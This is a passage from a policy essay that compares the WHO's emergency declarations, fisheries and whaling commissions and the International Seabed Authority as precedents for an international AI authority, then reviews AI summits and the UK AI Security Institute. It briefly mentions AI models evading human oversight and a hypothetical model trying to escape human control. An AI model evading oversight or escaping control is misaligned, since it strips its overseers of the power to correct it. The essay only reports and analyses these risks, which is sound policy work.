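Tedros acted much sooner when Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2026. On 17 May he declared an emergency in response to eight confirmed cases in Congo and two in Uganda, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. At a WHO (2026) briefing, he said he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

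WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons close to those a risk-averse planner would use. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. The virus was a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO treated uncertainty about the number of infections as a reason to act, whereas in 2014 it had treated poor data as a reason to wait.

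The WHO was selective about declaring emergencies that month. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares the Ebola outbreak with a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. The two had similar early death rates, at 33% and 27%, but hantavirus rarely passes between people, and the WHO declared no emergency over it.

The early alarm didn't stop Ebola in Congo. By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic* (Gambino and Nabunya, 2026) blames cuts in foreign aid as well as war, weak healthcare and the lack of a vaccine. *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (allAfrica, 2026) also argues that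 outside help came too late. But *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (KFF, 2026) finds that American money arrived at least as quickly as in earlier outbreaks, although the US had dismantled much of the organisation that used to manage it.

Uganda received the same warning and had much more success. When the committee met again in August, Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). It had started with only two known cases and had no war in the affected area.

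### Does blame for one error produce the opposite error?

The blame asymmetry discussed earlier for drug regulators could make WHO officials slower to act after being criticised for a false alarm and quicker to act after being criticised for delay. The table compares this prediction with the WHO's main decisions since 2009.

| Threat | Main criticism beforehand | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
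| MERS, 2013–14 | Exaggeration over influenza | Hesitation | No declaration in seven meetings |
| Polio, May 2014 | Exaggeration over influenza | Hesitation | Prompt declaration |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Exaggeration over influenza | Hesitation | Declaration after more than four months |
| Zika, February 2016 | Delay over Ebola | Haste | Declaration at the first meeting |
| Ebola in Congo, 2018–19 | Delay over Ebola | Haste | Three refusals, then a declaration after almost a year |
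| COVID-19, January 2020 | Delay over Ebola | Haste | Declaration at the second meeting, a week after the first |
| Mpox, 2022 | Delay over COVID-19 | Haste | Refusal in June, declaration in July |
| Ebola in Congo, 2026 | Delay over COVID-19 | Haste | Declaration before the committee met |

West Africa and the 2026 outbreak fit best, and both have some supporting evidence beyond the timing. The 2015 panel named the earlier criticism as a cause of the delay in West Africa. Craig and colleagues argue that the West African epidemic gave the WHO strong incentives to act early on Ebola. The July 2022 decision on mpox also fits, since the public blames the Director-General for a late alarm much more than it blames the committee's members.

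The clearest counterexample is the Congolese Ebola outbreak of 2018–19. The WHO had recently received the worst criticism in its history for responding slowly to Ebola, but it was slow again, and more than 1,600 people had died by the time Tedros declared an emergency. Polio also fits poorly, because Chan declared that emergency while her staff were arguing against declaring one for Ebola. MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, is weak evidence because it never spread widely enough to show that the committee had been wrong.

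Deference to the affected state explains some of these cases at least as well. In 2014 Guinea's government was reluctant to admit the extent of the outbreak. In January 2020 WHO officials praised China's openness in public but complained in private that it was withholding data, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. In 2026 Tedros consulted the health ministers of Congo and Uganda first and thanked both governments for their frankness. He therefore didn't have to defy anyone, and the speed of that declaration is weak evidence of what he would do if a powerful government objected.

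Worries about trade recur even when the affected government cooperates. In 2019 the committee on Congo thought a declaration might bring travel bans and economic harm without adding much to the response. A decision not to declare could also help prevent such harm. *What needs to be done to control the spread* suggests that regular statements from the MERS committee helped to reassure countries they didn't need travel restrictions.

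Lack of money may explain why the WHO responds slowly, but it is a weaker explanation for why it declares emergencies slowly, since a declaration costs little and helps the WHO raise funds. Poor information clearly contributed to the delay in West Africa, but it can't be the whole explanation, because information was also poor in 2009 and 2026, when the WHO declared emergencies within days of learning about the outbreaks.

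There have been too few decisions, made by only two Directors-General, to separate these causes statistically. The committees also give outsiders little information. Lucia Mullen and colleagues (2020) compared the committees' public statements and found that the committees had applied the legal criteria inconsistently. Africa's health agency, which declared a continental mpox emergency in 2024, the day before the WHO declared its own, has not disclosed how its advisers weighed their criteria or reached a decision, according to *From PHEIC to PHECs*. Blame probably contributed to the delay in 2014 and the haste in 2026, but it doesn't reliably predict the next decision.

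### Who pays for the WHO, and for what?

Member states pay fees that the WHO can spend as its governing assembly decides. In 2015 these fees covered less than a quarter of its budget, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel. The rest was voluntary, and donors chose how most of it could be spent. Members had also frozen the fees in cash terms for years, so the WHO's money had lost a third of its purchasing power since 2000. The panel found no core funds for emergency response. In 2022–23 the largest contributors were the US, Germany and the Gates Foundation, a private charity. The US contributed almost $1.3 billion over the two years.

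This money affects what the WHO works on. Devi Sridhar and Lawrence Gostin (2011) compared how the two kinds of funding were spent in 2008–09. About 60% of the voluntary money went to infectious diseases and about 4% to noncommunicable ones such as cancer and heart disease, which caused more than 60% of deaths worldwide. About 25% of the members' fees went to infectious diseases and 8% to noncommunicable ones. Donors may have good reasons to favor infectious diseases, since a vaccine often saves a life more cheaply than cancer treatment does. But a body that relied on its members' fees would evidently have chosen somewhat different work.

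Funding may also affect emergency declarations, though the evidence for this is weaker. Honigsbaum notes that polio already had a large eradication programme in 2014, which has depended heavily on earmarked money. The committee declared an emergency mainly because the disease's spread could make eradication fail. No comparable programme was at stake when Ebola appeared in Guinea. The difference is more likely to be because the WHO had more staff watching polio and more to lose if it returned than because donors asked for the declaration.

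An AI authority that relied on earmarked money could have the same problem. Its funders might pay generously for work on cyberattacks, which already cost them money, but leave almost nobody there studying loss of control. The authority could then be slow to notice the larger danger, even if nobody had told it to ignore that danger. WHO members agreed in 2022 to raise their fees in stages, aiming to cover half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest.

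### Withdrawal, budget cuts and new rules

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the US to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. His order cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, the political influence of other members and the size of American payments. The WHO cut its planned 2026–27 budget by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and began cutting a similar share of its staff.

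A government loses unusually little by leaving the WHO, because it can stop paying and still read the warnings the organisation publishes. An AI authority could make leaving less attractive by giving its members something outsiders can't get, such as access to chips. Acting early also failed to protect the WHO and its partners from politics. Turse (2026), in *Trump Administration Tries to Shift Blame for Ebola Response*, reports that the Trump administration, which had cut support for health workers in the region, was blaming others within weeks of the 2026 declaration.

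The remaining members have changed the rules only modestly. The 2015 panel had recommended an intermediate alert, below a full emergency, so that the WHO could warn governments sooner. The World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, adopted in 2024 and in force since September 2025, instead added a "pandemic emergency" level above a full emergency. The Director-General still has no formal alert for a threat that is worrying but may come to nothing. The US rejected the amendments.

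Members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Its central bargain is that countries will quickly share samples of dangerous viruses in return for a share of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. In July 2026 members were still negotiating the annex that sets out the details, according to WHO (2026), and the agreement can't open for signature without it. Even after a pandemic that killed millions, governments would not give the WHO power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, and the agreement states explicitly that the WHO gains no such power.

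### Which risks does the WHO avoid?

The WHO has often been risk-averse, but the risks it tried to avoid have varied. In West Africa in 2014 and Congo in 2018–19, it avoided the near-certain harm that declaring an emergency would do to a poor country's trade, and accepted a smaller chance of a much larger epidemic. A planner who feared very large losses would have done the opposite, as the WHO did in 2009 and 2026. Its decisions since 2022 suggest that Tedros has become more willing to risk a false alarm, though a disease spreading from a country whose government objects would be a harder test.

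This caution is also cheap, because declaring an emergency requires only a decision and an announcement. Detecting outbreaks early requires funding laboratories and trained staff for decades. By November 2014, only 64 countries had told the WHO that they met the Regulations' basic requirements for detecting and responding to outbreaks. The following year, after Ebola had killed thousands of people, members refused to raise their fees by 5%, an increase that a patient planner would have accepted.

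The WHO can't compel governments, so it also has to worry about how they will react to a warning. During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond its advice, and few of them informed it. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) describes the rules on travel and trade as part of a political bargain that states had little reason to honour once the WHO and the affected countries had failed to do their part. It says governments would probably not accept sanctions for breaking the rules.

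These restrictions discourage honesty, because a country that reports an outbreak promptly may lose tourists and exports. An AI authority that could only issue warnings would face a similar problem. If a company reported that its model had tried to escape human control, other countries might ban its products while its less candid competitors kept selling theirs.

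## What happens when an international body sets the pace of a profitable activity?

Some international bodies set limits, whereas the WHO can only warn its members. Fishing commissions decide how many tonnes their members may catch each year, and the whaling commission used to set yearly catch limits for whales. The International Seabed Authority decides whether companies may mine the deep ocean floor. An AI authority that set a yearly limit on computation would face a similar choice, because a strict limit costs members money now and brings benefits later.

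### Catching fish now or later

Suppose a fish stock would reach 100,000 tonnes if nobody fished it, and grows by 10% a year when it is small. Growth slows as the fish begin to run short of food. In the standard model, a stock of x tonnes grows each year by

0.1x(1 − x/100,000).

The fish stock grows fastest at 50,000 tonnes, when boats can catch 2,500 tonnes a year indefinitely. Scientists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield and usually base their advice on it.

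The fleet could instead fish the stock down to 15,000 tonnes. It would gain 35,000 tonnes immediately, but the smaller stock would support a catch of only 1,275 tonnes a year, so the fleet would lose 1,225 tonnes every year afterwards. At a discount rate of 1%, that loss is equivalent to losing 122,500 tonnes today, which is more than the gain, so a planner would leave the fish in the sea. At 7%, it is equivalent to losing only 17,500 tonnes, so the planner would catch them.

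In general, the best stock as a share of its unfished size is

½(1 − ρ/r),

where ρ is the discount rate and r is the growth rate of a small stock. Here the answer is 45% for a planner who discounts at 1%, 15% at 7%, and zero at 10% or more. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that the owner of a slow-breeding species, such as a whale, could therefore profit from wiping it out. The cost of finding the last animals often stops hunters before that.

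Sharing the stock can make even patient governments overfish. If one of five countries took the extra 35,000 tonnes for itself, it would bear only a fifth of the later loss, or 245 tonnes a year. At a 1% discount rate, that loss is equivalent to 24,500 tonnes today, which is less than the country would gain. A planner who owned the whole stock and discounted at 1% would stay close to the scientific limit, so that limit is a reasonable test of these bodies.

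### How healthy are the stocks on the high seas?

Groups of governments manage fish outside national waters through regional fisheries management organisations. *Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) scored all 18 of them, including the whaling commission, against 26 recommended practices. The average score was 57%. The paper also checked whether 48 stocks under 14 of these bodies were too small or being caught too fast. The average score in practice was 49%, and 32 of the 48 stocks failed at least one of the two tests. Most of the bodies had no visible positive effect on the size of their stocks.

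Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly slightly overstate their result when they conclude that good rules on paper had no connection with healthy stocks. The correlation between the scores on paper and in practice was 0.45, and with only 14 bodies a real link of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Some of the scores in practice also rest on a single stock, including the 100% for the Antarctic waters commission and the 0% for the southern bluefin tuna commission.

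A newer evaluation of 16 of these bodies, led by Gabrielle Carmine of Georgetown University, also found significant underperformance, according to Georgetown University's *High Seas at Risk*. Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) reports that the average score was 45.5 out of 100 and that, on average, more than half of the stocks each body's fleets target were overexploited or had collapsed. The questions differed from those in the 2010 study, so the lower score doesn't prove that management has got worse.

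### European ministers and scientific advice

In the European Union, fisheries ministers set most catch limits each December, after an international scientific council recommends a figure for each stock. *Landing the blame* found that between 2001 and 2015 the ministers set limits 20% above the recommended figures on average. Denmark and the UK gained the most extra fish by weight, and Spain and Portugal gained the most by percentage.

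EU ministers now set fishing limits closer to the scientific advice than they used to. *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* found that six in ten limits exceeded the advice between 2001 and 2019, but that the average excess fell from 39% to 10%. ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024*, which covers a somewhat different set of limits, found that the share above the advice fell from 48% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. The average limit in 2024 was 3% below the advice. Figures from the Council of the EU show that 67.5% of stocks in the north-east Atlantic and nearby waters were overfished in 2003, and that boats were fishing 31% of them too fast in 2024.

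A law probably helped. In 2013 the EU bound itself to bring fishing down to sustainable rates by 2020, so campaigners could judge each year's decision against that commitment. But ministers still didn't follow scientific advice for every stock. Scientists recommended a catch of zero for cod in the Celtic Sea, and ministers allowed boats to land 644 tonnes caught by accident. According to the campaign group Seas At Risk, scientists put the whole stock at about 585 tonnes. A strict limit of zero could have closed the haddock and whiting fisheries, because boats fishing for those species also catch cod.

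Governments often blame outsiders for overfishing, sometimes with good reason. The EU and its neighbours failed to agree on a mackerel limit for 2026. The European Commission (2025) said that the EU had set itself a provisional quota in line with scientific advice, while several member states complained of overfishing by countries outside the EU. But only EU members fish in the western Baltic, and years of overfishing have caused herring and cod stocks there to collapse, according to *Why Europe’s Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), from the German ocean research centre GEOMAR. Researchers there want someone independent of national interests to set the quotas.

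The western Baltic herring case is a discouraging precedent for an AI authority. Ministers chose the extra catch even though the EU has courts, inspectors and a shared budget, and no member could have gained much by leaving over herring.

### The bluefin tuna

An Atlantic bluefin tuna can weigh more than half a tonne and sell for tens of thousands of dollars in Japan. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages one stock in the western Atlantic and a larger one in the east, which breeds in the Mediterranean.

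In 2006 ICCAT's scientists advised cutting the eastern catch to about 15,000 tonnes. Governments set a quota of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and the scientists later estimated that boats had caught about 61,000. ICCAT then commissioned an outside review, which suggested a moratorium, according to the research group Tag-A-Giant (2008). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Backsliding by ICCAT Jeopardizes Future of Atlantic Fisheries* (2017) reports that the review used the words "international disgrace".

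At ICCAT's meeting in Marrakech in November 2008, some members proposed a 2009 limit below 15,000 tonnes, as scientists had advised. The other members rejected it, according to Oceana's *ICCAT Condemns Bluefin* (2008), and the meeting set the limit at 22,000 tonnes. Scoop's *Failure to Act May Push Bluefin Tuna to Extinction* quoted an adviser to the conservation union IUCN, who called this quota "incredibly shortsighted" and warned that it could only lead to collapse. Scientists had also asked ICCAT to close the spawning ground from May to July, but governments lengthened the existing closure by only two weeks.

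The European Commission defended the deal in a statement published by EUbusiness, pointing out that the quota would fall from 28,500 tonnes in 2008 to 19,950 in 2010, with shorter seasons and tougher controls. The argument about controls was reasonable, because boats had been catching twice their quota. Enforcing a limit of 22,000 tonnes could save more fish than setting one of 15,000 and not enforcing it. Tag-A-Giant agreed that better compliance would matter more than any cut in the quota, but doubted that it would happen.

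ICCAT was more careful with the western stock, which American boats fish. In *United States Pushes for Strong Measures to Protect Bluefin Tuna* (2008), the US government complained that ICCAT had not followed scientific advice in the east, and welcomed a cut in the west that the US had championed. That cut, from 2,100 to 1,900 tonnes for 2009, followed the scientific advice.

A year later, ICCAT cut the eastern quota for 2010 from the planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. The main change was a proposal by Monaco that CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, ban international trade in Atlantic bluefin. Japan bought most of the catch, so a ban would have ended most of the business. CITES members voted the proposal down in March 2010, after ICCAT had made its cut.

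| Year | Eastern bluefin quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 28,500 |
| 2009 | 22,000 |
| 2010 | 13,500 |
| 2011 | 12,900 |
| 2014 | 13,400 |
| 2017 | 23,155 |
| 2020 | 36,000 |
| 2023 | 40,570 |

ICCAT continued to show restraint after the threat had passed. Pew Charitable Trusts' *ICCAT Follows Scientific Advice on Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2012) reported that its 48 members followed the advice again that year. Inspectors had more success against illegal fishing, and an unusually large number of young fish had survived in the years before the cuts. The stock recovered faster than most experts had expected, and in 2021 IUCN moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern".

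ICCAT loosened its catch limits as soon as the numbers improved. Pew Charitable Trusts' *ICCAT Ignores Science and Increases Quota for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (2014) criticised it for raising the quotas for both stocks when, by Pew's account, the scientific advice was to keep them unchanged. In 2017 scientists said the stocks would keep growing only if quotas were at most 28,000 tonnes in the east and 1,000 in the west. ICCAT agreed to raise the eastern quota to 36,000 tonnes by 2020 and the western one to 2,350, though the western stock was at only 45–69% of its size in 1974, when it was already depleted.

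A planner would also have allowed a larger catch after good news, and the increases in the eastern quota have done no obvious harm. The western decision is harder to defend. In 2022 ICCAT adopted a formula that calculates both quotas from survey data, which leaves governments less to bargain over each year.

### How the whaling commission became strict

The countries that founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 wanted to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". For the Antarctic, the commission set a single catch limit each season, counted in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Each fleet raced to take as much of the limit as it could, starting with the largest animals, and the limit gave no separate protection to a species in decline.

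Scientists warned during the 1950s that the catch limit was too high, but whaling countries repeatedly resisted large cuts. Any member could exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days, and Norway and the Netherlands left for a time in 1959 in a dispute over shares. By the 1962–63 season the limit was 15,000 units, but the fleets could find only about 11,300. The commission cut the limit sharply over the next few years, and banned hunting Antarctic humpbacks in 1963 and blue whales soon afterwards.

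Trevor Branch and colleagues (2004) estimated that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 before industrial whaling to about 360 in the early 1970s. Soviet fleets added to the damage by killing about 180,000 whales that they never reported. The International Whaling Commission had no international observers on the factory ships until 1972.

In 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop all commercial whaling starting with the 1985–86 season. Three things had changed since it rejected a similar proposal in 1972. Membership had grown from about 15 countries to nearly 40, and most of the newcomers had no whaling industry. Campaigners had made whales a symbol of the environmental movement, especially in Europe and North America. And the industry had shrunk, because vegetable oil had replaced whale oil in margarine and there were too few large whales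 left to support the fleets. By 1982 only Japan and the Soviet Union still sent fleets to the Antarctic, so most of the countries that voted for the moratorium had nothing to give up.

The commission's scientists had not recommended the moratorium, and many thought that some stocks of minke whales, a smaller species, could support a limited hunt. They later developed a very cautious method of calculating safe catches, which the commission accepted in principle in 1994 but has never used to allow commercial whaling. Whaling is now hard to resume because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes, the same requirement that had made it hard to stop.

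Norway had objected to the moratorium and returned to commercial whaling in 1993. Japan used an exception for scientific research until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to restore some commercial hunting by 41 votes to 27. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

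Japan's departure did less harm to whales than one might expect, because Japan also ended its Antarctic hunts and has since generally killed fewer whales a year than it did just before leaving. Few Japanese people eat whale meat regularly, so leaving the commission brought Japan little money. An AI authority could not count on a departure doing so little harm, because a country that left could gain a great deal from the AI systems it built.

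More than twenty years after the moratorium began, Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly gave the commission 63% for its rules but only 33% for the state of nine whale stocks. The low score mostly reflects earlier hunting. Some humpback populations have nearly recovered to their original numbers, but Antarctic blue whales remain at a small fraction of theirs.

### The International Seabed Authority's two duties

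Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, which manufacturers use in batteries and steel. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals outside national waters belong to humanity as a whole. The convention created the International Seabed Authority to "organize, regulate, and control" mining there and to protect the seabed from its effects. Nobody has mined these minerals commercially yet, so the authority could be strict before any damage occurs. Oceanographers think mined habitats would be unlikely to recover on a human timescale.

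*Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, argues that the authority's structure favours mining. The convention was written on the assumption that mining would happen, and the authority would lose much of its purpose if it didn't. The authority also has a financial reason to favour mining. Contractors already pay fees to apply for and hold exploration contracts, and governments intend to fund the authority from mining revenue eventually. For now it depends mainly on contributions from its members, all of whom would save money if mining began. Many of them pay late. By mid-June 2026 the authority had received $7.3 million for the year, and only 51 members had paid in full, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026).

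The default rule for contracts also favours approval. Once a technical commission has recommended an application, the authority's 36-member Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in each of several groups of countries. One group consists of the four largest investors in seabed mining, so two of them could block a rejection that the other 34 members supported. The Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) reported that the Council had never blocked an exploration contract.

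The newspaper also accused the authority's staff of being too close to the companies. Sandor Mulsow, formerly the authority's top environmental official, compared its role to asking "the wolf to take care of the sheep". Michael Lodge, the secretary-general from 2017 to 2024, had appeared in a promotional video for DeepGreen, now called The Metals Company, and on stage with executives of another contractor to unveil a mining machine. In a private meeting, he told mining executives that he had no major concerns about contractors' performance, while several governments were complaining that some contractors had failed to report environmental data. Some contractors had taken only one biological sample for every 4,000 square miles.

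The authority disputed the findings. It said Lodge met governments and contractors as part of his job, and that it had little control over how others used images of him. Lodge argued that the effects of mining were predictable and manageable, and that no industry could have started if people had first needed to know all its consequences. The Metals Company says that taking nodules from the seabed does far less harm than mining on land.

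U4 also reports that in 2022 the President of the Council was the head of an exploration contractor, and that some members of the technical commission have worked for contractors. Nobody has independently investigated the accusations of misconduct, and the authority has no mechanism for doing so. This is strong evidence of conflicts of interest, but it does not meet the standard of proof for capture discussed earlier, because the companies have not obtained permission to mine, which is what they most want.

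### Deadlock, new leadership and the American route

In August 2024 the members voted 79 to 34 to replace Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer and environmental regulator (Lipton 2024, *New York Times*). An ambassador who supported Lodge had earlier offered Carvalho a job if she left the race. The ambassador said Lodge had approved the offer, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. Lodge dismissed the accusations against him that year as unfounded gossip.

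The authority still hasn't finished the rules for commercial mining. In 2021 Nauru, the Pacific state that sponsors one of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, used a clause that gave the Council two years to complete them, and the Council missed the deadline. Members make such decisions by consensus. In July 2026, 46 countries were calling for a moratorium or a precautionary pause while others complained of delay, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Many contractors are spending less on exploration than they had planned, and blame the missing rules.

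The International Seabed Authority has allowed no mining, which is what a risk-averse planner might choose while scientists know so little about the deep sea. But most of its members have not called for a pause. Mining remains on hold because the members can't agree on the rules, and because the nodules might not sell for enough to cover the cost of raising them.

The US never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law that lets US companies mine in international waters. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for areas between Hawaii and Mexico, in the seabed authority's territory. In August 2026 NOAA, the American agency responsible for oceans, announced in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that the subsidiary's combined application to explore and mine contained all the required information. Conservation groups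 sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application because the agency had not let the public see the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The company expects a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The US has also begun to open its own waters, where the authority has no power. In November 2026 it awarded its first seabed exploration leases, covering 31.5 million acres, to a company that bid $6 million (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

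The Metals Company is using both routes. Two of its other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the seabed authority. In January 2026 Carvalho asked all 21 contractors whether anything might put them in breach of their obligations. The two subsidiaries asked an international tribunal to stop the inquiry. In July the tribunal told the authority to explain its procedure to them, and told both sides to avoid aggravating the dispute. The inquiry can continue, according to a PINA report. Also in July, the Council extended the contract of one of the two, Nauru Ocean Resources, but stressed that the extension did not signal approval.

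Greenpeace alleges that data the subsidiaries gathered under these contracts helped the American application. If so, membership made it easier to bypass the authority. An AI authority could create the same problem if it gave a company access to shared safety research or secure data centres and the company could later move to a country outside the agreement.

Almost all the members reaffirmed in July that only the authority may regulate this mining, but they couldn't agree even to ask the tribunal what the law says about mining without the authority's permission. One veteran delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that commercial mining without agreed international rules was once inconceivable but "can no longer be ruled out".

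### When did strict limits come?

| Activity | When limits became strict | Had serious damage already happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic whaling | 1960s for the largest species, 1980s for all | Yes for blue, fin and humpback whales, no for minke whales |
| Pollock in the central Bering Sea | 1993 | Yes, the stock had collapsed |
| Eastern bluefin tuna | 2010 | Yes, the stock was badly depleted |
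| EU fisheries | Gradually, mostly since the 2000s | Yes, most stocks were overfished |
| Fishing in the central Arctic Ocean | 2021 | No, commercial fishing had not begun |
| Deep-sea mining | No commercial mining allowed so far | No |

In most of these cases, governments became strict only after the damage was plain, and even then the damage alone was not enough. ICCAT had the evidence it needed in 2006 but made its deepest cut only after a threatened trade ban meant its members could lose their main market if they kept overfishing. The whaling commission banned all whaling once most of its members had nothing to lose from a ban.

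The central Arctic is the clearest example of early caution. Melting ice was opening its waters to fishing boats, and nobody knew what lived there. In 2018 nine governments, including the US, Russia and China, and the EU agreed to keep commercial fleets out for at least 16 years while scientists studied the area. The agreement came into force in 2021. No companies were fishing there yet, so the governments gave up little by waiting. For AI, it is too late for this in most areas, since companies already earn large revenues from it. An authority might still manage something similar for particular uses or training methods that nobody has begun to sell.

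These comparisons are limited because overfishing usually leaves some fish, so a commission that acts late can still recover from its mistake, as ICCAT did. Even with fish, recovery isn't certain. Fleets took about 1.4 million tonnes of pollock from the international part of the Bering Sea in 1989, and the stock had almost disappeared by 1992. Governments have kept the fishery closed since 1993, and there still aren't enough pollock to reopen it.

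Governments have a stronger selfish reason to be careful with AI than with fishing, because an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to try again. But fishing commissions had years of falling catches as a warning and still mostly acted late. An AI authority would get a comparable warning only if smaller accidents came first and people recognised them as signs of the larger danger.

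## What have the AI bodies created since 2023 done?

Since 2023, governments have held four AI summits, founded national testing institutes, and set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations. The record of these bodies is more direct evidence about an AI authority than the history of tuna or uranium regulation, but it is short, and none of them can set a worldwide limit as a fishing commission can. Nearly all of them can only test, report and recommend.

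### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, though no accident had prompted it. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that year. He recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them.

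| Summit | Who signed | What the text contained on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Specific dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight |
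| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | General support for safe and trustworthy AI, with no warning of catastrophe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary work on secure and trusted AI, with no warning like Bletchley's |

The strongest promise came from 16 companies, which agreed at Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company would choose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company that broke its promise.

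The evidence of danger had not become more reassuring by the time of the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, appeared less than two weeks earlier and described the severe risks in much more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had. The main change was political. Donald Trump had returned to office, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain gave a different reason for refusing to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security.

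The host and the guest list also affected the agenda. Britain invited a small group to discuss the most advanced models, while France and India invited many more countries and chose broader themes. Governments without a leading AI company have good reason to ask about access, jobs and languages. A long list of signatures is also a poor measure of commitment. The US signed in New Delhi, even though the head of its delegation said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

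### The British institute drops the word "Safety"

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute would test models, do research and share information. It was not a regulator, and it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

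On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that experts worried the government was turning from safety to national security. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change.

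| Area of work | Founding paper, 2023 | After the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | An early priority for testing | Kept |
| Crime | Included under misuse | Expanded, with a new team on criminal misuse |
| Biased outputs and effects on democracy | An early priority for testing | Bias dropped |
| Loss of human control | An early priority for testing | Kept |
| Power over the release of models | None | None |

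Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" and that its work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. This was only partly right, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs within one of its four areas for early tests. The institute lost that part of its job but kept the part that matters most for a catastrophe. In the same statement, Kyle accepted that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

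The institute's later work supports him on this point. In March 2026 the minister told Parliament that the institute was studying how AI might evade human control, and that its Alignment Project would distribute up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 30 November the institute published its *Technical primer* on AI systems that help build their successors. A risk-averse planner with a limited budget might have made the same choice in 2025, dropping bias to concentrate on weapons and loss of control.

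The new name came with more talk of growth. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and research. The department that housed the institute was therefore partnering with a company whose models the institute tested. The emphasis on growth was only partly new, because the founding paper had already predicted that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". The government now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office.

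The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million. The latest British budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but this pays for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as tests of frontier AI, so the institute's share isn't clear from these figures.

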